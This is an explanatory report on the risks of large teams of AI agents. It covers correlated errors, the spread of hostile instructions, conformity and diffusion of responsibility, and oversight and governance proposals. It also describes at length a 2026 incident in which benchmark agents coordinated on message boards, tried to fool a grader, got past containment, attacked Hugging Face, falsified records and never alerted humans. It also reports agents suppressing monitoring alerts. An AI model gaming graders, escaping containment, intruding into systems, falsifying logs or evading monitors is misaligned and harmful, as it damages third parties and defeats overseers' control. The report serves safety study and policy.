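| Selection pressures | Training or competition favors harmful traits | Over simulated generations, GPT-4 agents became less cooperative |
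| Destabilizing dynamics | Agents react to each other's reactions | In 2010, trading programs worsened a crash that took about $1 trillion off US stocks in 15 minutes |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make threats they can't take back | The Soviet Union built a system to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated its leaders |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | A termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could |
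| Multi-agent security | A group gives attackers new openings | An attacker splits a harmful job among models that each seem safe |

Many of these examples involve simple programs or models that are years out of date. Hammond and colleagues had a case study for every factor except emergent agency, and they called their discussion of it "necessarily quite speculative."

### Ten reviewers with one blind spot

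Suppose ten agents review every change to the accounting program, and each misses 30% of the bugs. If they missed bugs independently, a bug would get past all ten about six times in a million.

Now suppose the ten reviewers are copies of one model, and 25% of the bugs are of a kind that this model never notices. Each copy also misses about 7% of the other bugs, so it still misses 30% in total. The nine extra reviewers now only reduce the share of bugs that get through from 30% to 25%. The developer could not have discovered this by testing one reviewer, since it misses 30% in both cases.

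A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent reviewers that a group of k is worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the correlation between two reviewers' mistakes. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. In the example φ is 0.78, so the ten copies are worth 1.25 independent reviewers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best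 single model. Independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

Adding more models of this kind would barely help. With a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. Even on the items where all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time.

These figures may exaggerate the problem for a software team. A third of Kohli's items came from the ones people disagreed about most, so some of the "mistakes" are defensible readings. There is much less room for disagreement about whether a program rounds tax correctly.

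On the other hand, a team of copies probably shares more blind spots than nine different models do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, have the same underlying architecture, or are individually more accurate. The last finding suggests that the problem could grow as models improve. For Lin's reviewers at Cursor, seeing different parts of the work may do more to prevent shared mistakes than running on different models.

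### How errors and instructions spread

An error rate that is tolerable in one agent can become serious when agents build on each other's output. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles eight times in a row, in various styles. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about each article using only the latest version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60%.

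That is a loss of about 6% of the remaining facts per rewrite, which might seem acceptable in a test of one rewrite. The experiment probably overstates the loss in a current team, because it used GPT-3.5, an old model, and some styles, such as humor, in which writers tend to drop details. But a planner that summarizes other planners' summaries faces the same problem.

Hostile instructions can spread much faster when many agents interact, because an agent that obeys them may also pass them on. Hammond and colleagues report that Gu and colleagues used a single doctored image to compromise a simulated network of up to a million agents through the agents' routine exchanges. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of compromised agents doubles every round, one becomes about a million in 20 rounds. Lee and Tiwari found that plain-text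 instructions can also replicate from agent to agent.

How far such an attack spreads depends on how many others each agent messages, as well as on how well each agent resists. Suppose a model resists 90% of hostile messages. If each compromised agent writes to five others, it compromises half an agent on average, and the attack dies out. If it writes to 20, it compromises two on average, and the attack keeps growing. Testing the model alone would give the same 90% in both cases.

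Cursor's worker agents don't message each other, which protects them fairly well from messages of this kind. Shared files leave them more exposed, because hundreds of agents may read the same one.

### Drift toward agreement

Agents can also settle on the same choice without being asked to agree. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave every agent in a group one of two meaningless options (*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in August 2026). At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the others' choices and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and weren't told to follow the majority (Öz, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, 2026).

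Most of the models followed it anyway. Let m be the share of agents that favor the first option minus the share that favor the second. The chance that an agent picks the first option is then roughly

½ × (tanh(βm) + 1)

where tanh is a standard S-shaped curve and β, the "majority force," depends on the model and the size of the group. Suppose 60 of 100 agents favor the first option, so that m is 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent picks that option about 60% of the time, and the lead stays about the same. If β is 3, it does so 77% of the time, and the lead tends to grow. Below 1, the lead shrinks and the group stays divided.

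Winning over the last few holdouts takes a stronger majority force, about 2.0 in a group of 50 and 3.5 in a group of 1,000. For most models, this force also weakens as the group grows, so full agreement becomes very unlikely above a certain size. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study.

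*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that the limit on group size comes from how models read long lists. When three quarters of the agents agreed, a model could tell which side was ahead at any group size, but it was worse at detecting narrow majorities as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues had tested something similar and found that models counted about equally well at any list length. If reading is the problem, a team whose harness shows a tally of votes might reach agreement at almost any size.

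Agents on a team often need to agree. Those building the accounting program must all store money in the same format, though the choice of format matters less. But if the first few pick one that causes rounding errors, the rest may adopt it because it is already the most common. Öz quotes De Marzo's warning that individually well-aligned agents can settle into "collectively misaligned states" through conformity alone.

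The experiment doesn't show how likely this is. It had no right answer, so it couldn't test whether agents resist a wrong majority. The debate experiments described earlier, in which discussion sometimes led groups to a wrong answer, are more direct evidence, though they used small groups.

### Safety as another agent's job

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that a team can make much more dangerous choices than a single agent running the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, while a missed case meant a death.

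The two goals were incompatible. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445 or more. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how to trade them off.

In each team, a project manager divided the program into eight parts, and eight programmers worked without contact with each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught about 59 percentage points less of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs, missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models.

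Stronger models don't always have larger gaps. On another task in the study, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Team members were less likely than a single agent to check whether the finished program was safe. When they did find that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as outside their job.

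No agent was responsible for the safety of the whole program. Sticking to an assigned part is often sensible, since an agent that freely rewrites other agents' code can also cause harm. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap. The most effective fix was to put one programmer in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. This supports the explanation, although the written requirements also made the agents more cautious in general. All five models came from Anthropic. The study also treats the single agent's choice as the right one, which is easier to accept for sepsis than for many business decisions.

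*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 22,500 interactions where a model could either solve a logic problem itself or go along with a group. The paper reports a measurable bystander effect, even though the model wasn't exchanging messages with any other agents.

There is also a theoretical argument for putting one agent in charge. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that a group can avoid diffused responsibility, where several agents could each have prevented an outcome, only if a single member decides. A group of more than two can elect that member. The proof doesn't explain why an agent that would prevent a harm when working alone fails to do so in a team.

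### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest known case of agents forming a harmful group began with a test of separate agents. The main account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization.

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program using one particular weakness. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into this way, so many agents had impossible tasks.

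On July 8, one of these agents left a message where others could find it, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents bypassed the safeguards meant to keep them apart and contained.

The attack resulted from a false belief. Within hours, the agents could produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they thought a grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the answers would have passed. Agents told new arrivals about the supposed grader, and hundreds of them worked for days on ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information there about how the grading worked.

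### How the group organized itself

Coordinators soon emerged among these agents, although nobody had given any of them a leading role. About ten hours after the first message, an agent joined with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it detailed notes and let it take over the research. The new agent decided to delegate and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

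Other agents coordinated the attack itself and assigned participants to different parts of it. The group also developed its own rules. Agents assigned owners to shared resources and sent messages telling others to hold, stop or veto an action. Agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes twice. The first mailbox never received a message, but other agents copied the second, and the practice spread.

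This organization often worked badly. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. Another had its files overwritten even though it had asked for a hold. Even so, the investigators think the group reached results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run.

Some of those results depended on agents risking their own tasks, for instance by running experiments on the grading that could crash their own runs. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent that had promised to take part tried to delay by two hours. Another urged it to keep its word because the result would "save hundreds," and the first agent apparently went through with the experiment.

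Many of the agents that volunteered for these sacrifices thought they had little to lose, because they believed the grader would fail them anyway. The agent that first suggested one such experiment decided not to run it at the end of its own task because the risk to its score seemed too high.

### Nearly all joined, and none raised the alarm

On July 11, an agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems. About 20% of the agents active on the board were taking part in the attack at that point, and over 90% of the 533 agents active during this period soon joined.

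The investigators had AI agents analyze the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Only 25 were acting on an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 wanted to help their peers.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another kept using its access but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines.

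In one case an objection did stop the group. An agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it. The objecting agent was apparently the one that had found the way into Hugging Face.

No agent alerted a human. In about 1,300 records of agents' work, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some agents thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. The programmers in the sepsis experiment also noticed a problem and left it to others.

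### What the investigators could not check

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far more material than they could read, with many records running to millions of tokens. So they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to search and summarize the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators didn't notice the agents lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

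The figures on motives are among the least certain, because the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. The investigators also estimate that their records are missing almost 10% of the relevant activity, and at least 7% of the records contain small sections that the agents falsified.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. It could remove confidential information, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some judgment calls in the report, but it stands by its conclusions. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse.

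### One bad test, or a general tendency?

The incident may reflect one model and one faulty test more than agents in general. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and describes as "highly-persistent." Many had impossible tasks, and some had enough budget to run for days. According to one researcher, the agents had also been trained to work with other agents, which may have led them to treat requests on the board as legitimate instructions. The attack might not have happened with a different model and solvable tasks.

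There is also good evidence that such groups form easily. OpenAI has said its agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May. On July 6 it switched to a fresh system, which erased the messages on an earlier board. Two days later, agents in the new test set up two more boards within about six hours, and the founder of the second didn't know about the first. These were all OpenAI's agents, though, and training may have taught them the habit if message boards had helped some of them earn rewards.

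The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is publicly available, although OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity filters for the test. It made up about 10% of the agents on the board but 5% of the attackers. By a rough calculation, 30% of the Sol agents on the board and 60% of the research model's agents there joined the attack. This suggests that the research model was more prone to join but that the problem was not limited to it, although the two groups may have been active at different times.

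The 90% figure shows how quickly agents that were already breaking the rules joined a larger effort, not what a typical agent would do. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents (6% at most) used the board, and most of those had found it while looking for a way to cheat.

Whether the group had a goal of its own is also debatable. Hammond and colleagues suggest attributing a goal to a group only when it helps predict the group's behavior. The agents' individual goals predict most of what happened, since each was trying to pass its test and expected information about the grader to help. The sacrifices and the free sharing of discoveries are harder to explain that way. The incident is therefore a plausible, but not clear, first example of emergent agency among advanced agents.

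The impossible tasks and the persistent model were probably important in starting the attack. Once hundreds of agents were in contact, each new arrival found a plan, a role and many others already taking part, and needed little else to join. Removing impossible tasks from a test would make an attack like this less likely to start, but it would not change what happens when an agent with some other reason to break the rules finds such a group.

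To help separate the two explanations, researchers could give several companies' models both solvable and impossible tasks in a sealed simulation. Some agents would work alone, while others would find a message board where an attack is already under way. If agents with solvable tasks also joined the attack, or if other companies' models joined as readily as OpenAI's did, the faulty test and the research model would explain much less of what happened in July.

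## How can people direct a large team and answer for what it does?

People can set a large team's goal, limit what its agents may do and stop it, but they can check only a small part of its work. Suppose each of 1,000 agents needs one human judgment a day, such as whether it may delete some old sales records, and a person can make 50 good judgments a day. The team then needs 20 people. In general,

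people needed = agents × judgments per agent per day / judgments per person per day

If each agent needs a judgment every hour, around the clock, the number rises to 480. A team as large as the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem would need 200 people if each agent needed one judgment a day.

A reviewer who makes fifty judgments in an eight-hour day has less than ten minutes for each. In the second Fermat run, the average agent wrote about two million tokens, or 1.5 million words, in 28.7 hours. At 250 words a minute, the reviewer could read less than 0.2% of that agent's output in ten minutes, and would have to rely on a summary, probably one that an agent wrote.

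### What reviewers miss

The 50 judgments also have to be good. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and some had a fault that passed them. People readily noticed a fault when a check failed. They often missed faults that passed the checks, and were often highly confident when they missed one. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the fault but misread it.

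People become less careful with an AI system once it has a good record. In an earlier round of interviews, one regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a situation a little closer to supervising a team. They asked 12 employees of a large technology company to use agents to run three web tasks at the same time. The people and their agents got 16 of 31 attempts wrong, not counting runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time. Ten of the 12 people gave a wrong answer when asked how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

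The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test, 12 reviewers found errors faster with the display, but their accuracy barely improved. Reviewers who missed an error were also more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. This is worrying for large teams, because a lead agent's summary mostly describes the process.

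All of these studies are small, and none involved a team of agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight uses artificial tasks or is purely conceptual. Nobody seems to have measured how well people review the work of hundreds of agents, so the figure of 50 is only an illustration.

### Sampling, delegating and skipping review

A company that doesn't want to pay 20 reviewers could have one person check 50 of the day's 1,000 results at random. If 1% of the results have a serious fault, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

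1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 40%

If the reviewer notices only half of the faults, the chance of finding one in a day falls to 22%. Over five days it rises to 71%, so sampling will probably reveal a fault that recurs. But if one agent emails customer records to a stranger once, the day's sample has only a 5% chance of including it.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind suggest using risk to decide which cases a person reviews. Routine work that is easy to undo goes ahead, and a person has to step in when the system is uncertain or meets something unexpected. They warn that too many requests for approval cause alarm fatigue, in which people approve everything without much thought. Choosing by risk moves the problem of oversight to whatever decides which of 1,000 results are risky, and that will usually be software or another agent.

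Agents can review work much faster than people, but copies of a model share blind spots. In the sepsis experiment, having agents review each other did not reliably make the program safer. Agents may also interfere with their monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as Boone notes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The same month, METR announced that two outside researchers had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities. A similar test at Anthropic in March had found several.

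Skipping human review is reasonable when a computer can check the result completely. Nobody had to read the 13 million lines of the first Fermat proof. Tomašev and colleagues would extend this to other work through "contract-first decomposition," in which a lead agent keeps splitting a task until a test, a proof or some other available method can check the output of every part. People could then have far fewer judgments to make, but someone would still have to judge whether the tests check for the right thing, and a program can fail even when all its parts pass.

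### How a goal changes on the way down

Suppose the owner of the shops tells the lead agent to clean up old records but keep anything the tax office might ask for. The lead agent tells a planner to remove duplicate and outdated records. The planner tells a worker to delete everything more than five years old. Each instruction is a fairly natural reading of the one before, but the worker may delete records the owner wanted to keep.

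Tomašev and colleagues use a term from management theory to explain how small misunderstandings pass down a chain of agents unnoticed. An agent's zone of indifference is the range of instructions it will follow without questioning them. A request to delete old records, for example, falls inside the zone because it breaks no obvious rule. Agents may also be reluctant to challenge a lead agent, much as junior aircrew can hesitate to correct a captain.

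A condition can also get lost in handoffs. If each handoff preserves it 95% of the time, it survives three handoffs 86% of the time, so on average about 140 of 1,000 workers never receive it. The losses would come in clusters, because when a planner near the top omits the condition, nobody below that planner receives it.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that when an instruction is allowed but ambiguous, an agent should question it or ask a person. This would help, but if every worker asked one question a day, answering them would take up all 20 reviewers' time. Attaching the owner's original conditions to every assignment would probably take less work. In the sepsis experiment, the most effective fix included having the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole team.

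### Authority to act and to stop

Delegating a task also means handing over some authority. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent pass on only the permissions a subtask needs, so that

worker's permissions ⊆ planner's permissions ⊆ lead agent's permissions

An agent that imports bank statements might be allowed to read them and write to one folder, but not to make payments, which would limit the damage if an attacker tricked it. Agents could hold permissions for routine work permanently but get dangerous ones only for the length of a task, in some cases after a person approved. Agents would need a separate permission to grant permissions to others, because an agent that handles payroll well may be a poor judge of which agents to trust with it.

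Limiting what each agent may do may not limit what the group can do. If one agent may read salaries and another may send email, together they can leak the salaries. Tomašev and colleagues suggest writing the rules as code, so that an organization can check the combined effect of all its permissions in advance. The check depends on how well the organization knows the ways its agents can communicate, and agents can use channels that nobody approved, as OpenAI's agents did with message boards in July 2026.

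Stopping a team is also harder than stopping a single agent. If the owner shuts down only the lead agent, the other 999 may carry on with their last instructions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a shutdown system must track every job that agents have started or passed to others, and that it needs a safe way to resume work in case the stop was a mistake. The paper proposes giving the power to stop agents to authorized people and perhaps also to some automated systems, which can react faster.

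People can't stop a team from causing harm until they notice a problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behavior and when OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in the attack. One person judging 50 actions a day would need about 352 working days to review them all.

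### Identifying agents

To hold anyone responsible, people first have to know which agent acted and for whom. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe three tools for this:

- Identity binding links an agent to a person or company, much as a license plate links a car to its owner. The link doesn't have to be public, as long as the authorities can look it up when they need to.
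- Certification lets someone vouch for facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use.
- An agent ID is a unique label for one instance, which can also carry the other two kinds of information.

The ID belongs to an instance because two copies of the same model can work for different people. It can also link an agent to the sub-agents it starts, so an agent couldn't hide a harmful job by splitting it among them. The login tokens that agents use today can't do this, and they work for only one service at a time.

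*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers for agents, along with monitoring and logs, before the largest teams existed. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes adding a time limit, with each agent carrying a credential that its human owner has digitally signed and that expires on a set date. The owner can cancel the credential earlier if the agent misbehaves.

Chan and colleagues also warn that thieves could steal an ID, attackers could use IDs to find valuable targets, and less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. A certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. TrustARC certified the privacy policies of websites, often without checking them, and a 2009 study by Edelman found that the sites it had certified were less trustworthy than others.

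Identifiers also depend on accurate records, and OpenAI's agents falsified some of theirs in July. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends logs that agents can add to but not alter. METR argued in October that companies should treat their tools for observing agents as critical to security.

### Teams with several owners

So far, one company has owned the whole team. Now suppose the shops' agent hires a tax firm's agent, which buys exchange rates from a third company's agent. The three agents need a common way to communicate, such as Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that began at Google. The Linux Foundation released version 1.0 in March 2026, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). An agent using A2A publishes a card that lists what it can do and what it charges. Another agent can then send it a task and receive updates, such as a notice that the task is blocked.

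*Intelligent AI Delegation* compares A2A with three other protocols:

| Protocol | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | How agents connect to tools and data | Partial permissions, such as read-only access; liability |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | How agents find each other, assign tasks and report progress | Proof that the work is right; agreeing on scope, cost and liability in advance |
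| AP2 | Signed permission to spend up to a set amount | The quality of the work; getting money back |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | How agents find, order and pay for products | Tasks that are not purchases |

In A2A, for example, the tax firm's agent can mark the job complete, and the shops' agent accepts this without further proof. Tomašev and colleagues wrote their comparison shortly before version 1.0 came out, so some of these gaps may have narrowed. But *Law at the Speed of AI*, from November, still finds that existing protocols don't settle who is legally responsible for what an agent does.

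Contracts could fill part of this gap. Under the scheme in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, if the exchange rates are wrong, the shops claim against the tax firm, even if its supplier is to blame, and the tax firm then claims against the supplier. In long chains, the scheme adds "liability firebreaks," points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. Agents are not legal entities, so in practice their owners would be liable.

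Cheap agents may not be able to afford this. If the tax agent charges $5 and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss, the expected loss is $50, ten times the fee. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that agents put down a deposit, but the agent in their sample bid charges about $5 and deposits only 50 cents. Without insurance, most agents would probably stop and ask, returning many decisions to the person at the top.

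### Proposals for governing groups

*Distributional AGI Safety* goes beyond contracts between pairs of agents. It argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with different skills, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. Safety tests of single agents could miss it. The proposal builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which describes controlled markets, or sandboxes, where agents trade services with each other. It has four layers of protection:

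1. The market's rules restrict agents' contact with the outside world, reward safe behavior and slow or halt trading when activity looks dangerous.
2. Each agent has to meet minimum safety standards before it can join.
3. People and software watch the whole network for collusion or sudden jumps in ability.
4. Laws, insurance and international agreements provide outside enforcement.

Under one of the market's rules, agents would pay for the harm they do to shared resources. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with 95% redundant text would pay a high fee, because it would make everyone else's searches worse. The overseers would keep some of their warning thresholds secret, since agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

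Tomašev and colleagues suggest that liability law treat a group of agents somewhat like a company. When employees cause harm together, the law can hold the company liable without working out each person's share. This makes sense for a team with one owner, but it is harder to apply to agents from ten companies that happened to work together, because that group has no assets of its own to pay damages.

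Tomašev and colleagues raise several serious objections to their own proposal. Agents are useful only if they can affect the outside world, but every connection that lets them do so can also let harm out. A large group could produce more decisions than people can check. Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so careless agents could win customers from careful ones. Whoever runs the market would have great power, which other people or the agents might try to capture. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that many of their measures still need to be developed.

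The proposal also fits today's largest teams poorly, because they have mostly worked for a single developer that assigns the work directly and doesn't need a market. A market's rules also bind only the agents that stay inside it. An automatic halt could easily have caught the burst of messages in July, but only if someone had been monitoring where the agents were posting. The parts about monitoring and shutdown therefore seem more useful in the near term than the parts about prices.

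### Inquiries after the July incident

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. Under the proposal, companies would log cases in which agents act against people's intentions, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had documented 44 such cases at four companies in May, according to The Decoder. Investigators would try to establish what the agents did, whether instances colluded, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behavior. They would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. This could take weeks or months.

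METR and Redwood Research carried out a much narrower inquiry in August. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that the investigators took no payment from OpenAI, which removes one conflict of interest. But they couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it, so they could describe how the group behaved but not test why.

### The California lawsuit

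On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Boone reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and of making deceptive promises about safety. Bonta calls this a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the public, and asks the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. He also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

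The suit focuses on the company's conduct, so the court shouldn't have to divide the blame among 700 agents. It also doesn't blame whoever was supervising the test. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone," in which a person with little real control is included mainly to take the blame. If one of the 20 reviewers approved a harmful step among the day's 50 decisions, blaming that reviewer would ignore the company's choice to have 20 reviewers for 1,000 agents.

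How people describe the agents can affect whom they blame. Fortune (2026) reports a dispute over Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents' message boards as several AI "civilizations." Critics objected that this distracted from OpenAI's responsibility and its lax security. Fortune's writer accepted their point about responsibility but thought the comparison helped the public understand what had happened. Both views can be right, since a company can be responsible for a group of agents whose behavior it didn't plan.

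### New rules

Lawmakers responded quickly, mostly with proposals. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models, and another bill in Congress, from six House members of both parties, would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Senator Josh Hawley planned an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* reports that California's legislature also advanced SB-813, a bill on independent organizations that would verify AI systems. Tech Policy Press points out that much of AI governance is still voluntary, and that developers largely decide how to test their models and what to disclose.

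These proposals mainly concern models and the companies that develop them. None appears to set rules for groups of agents, such as who must be able to stop a team or how many agents one person may supervise. The lack of such rules may not matter much when a team consists of copies of one model. Nearly all the agents in the July attack ran on one model, so an order to halt that model would have stopped most of the group. Halting one model would do much less against a team that mixes models from several developers, because the remaining agents could take over the work.
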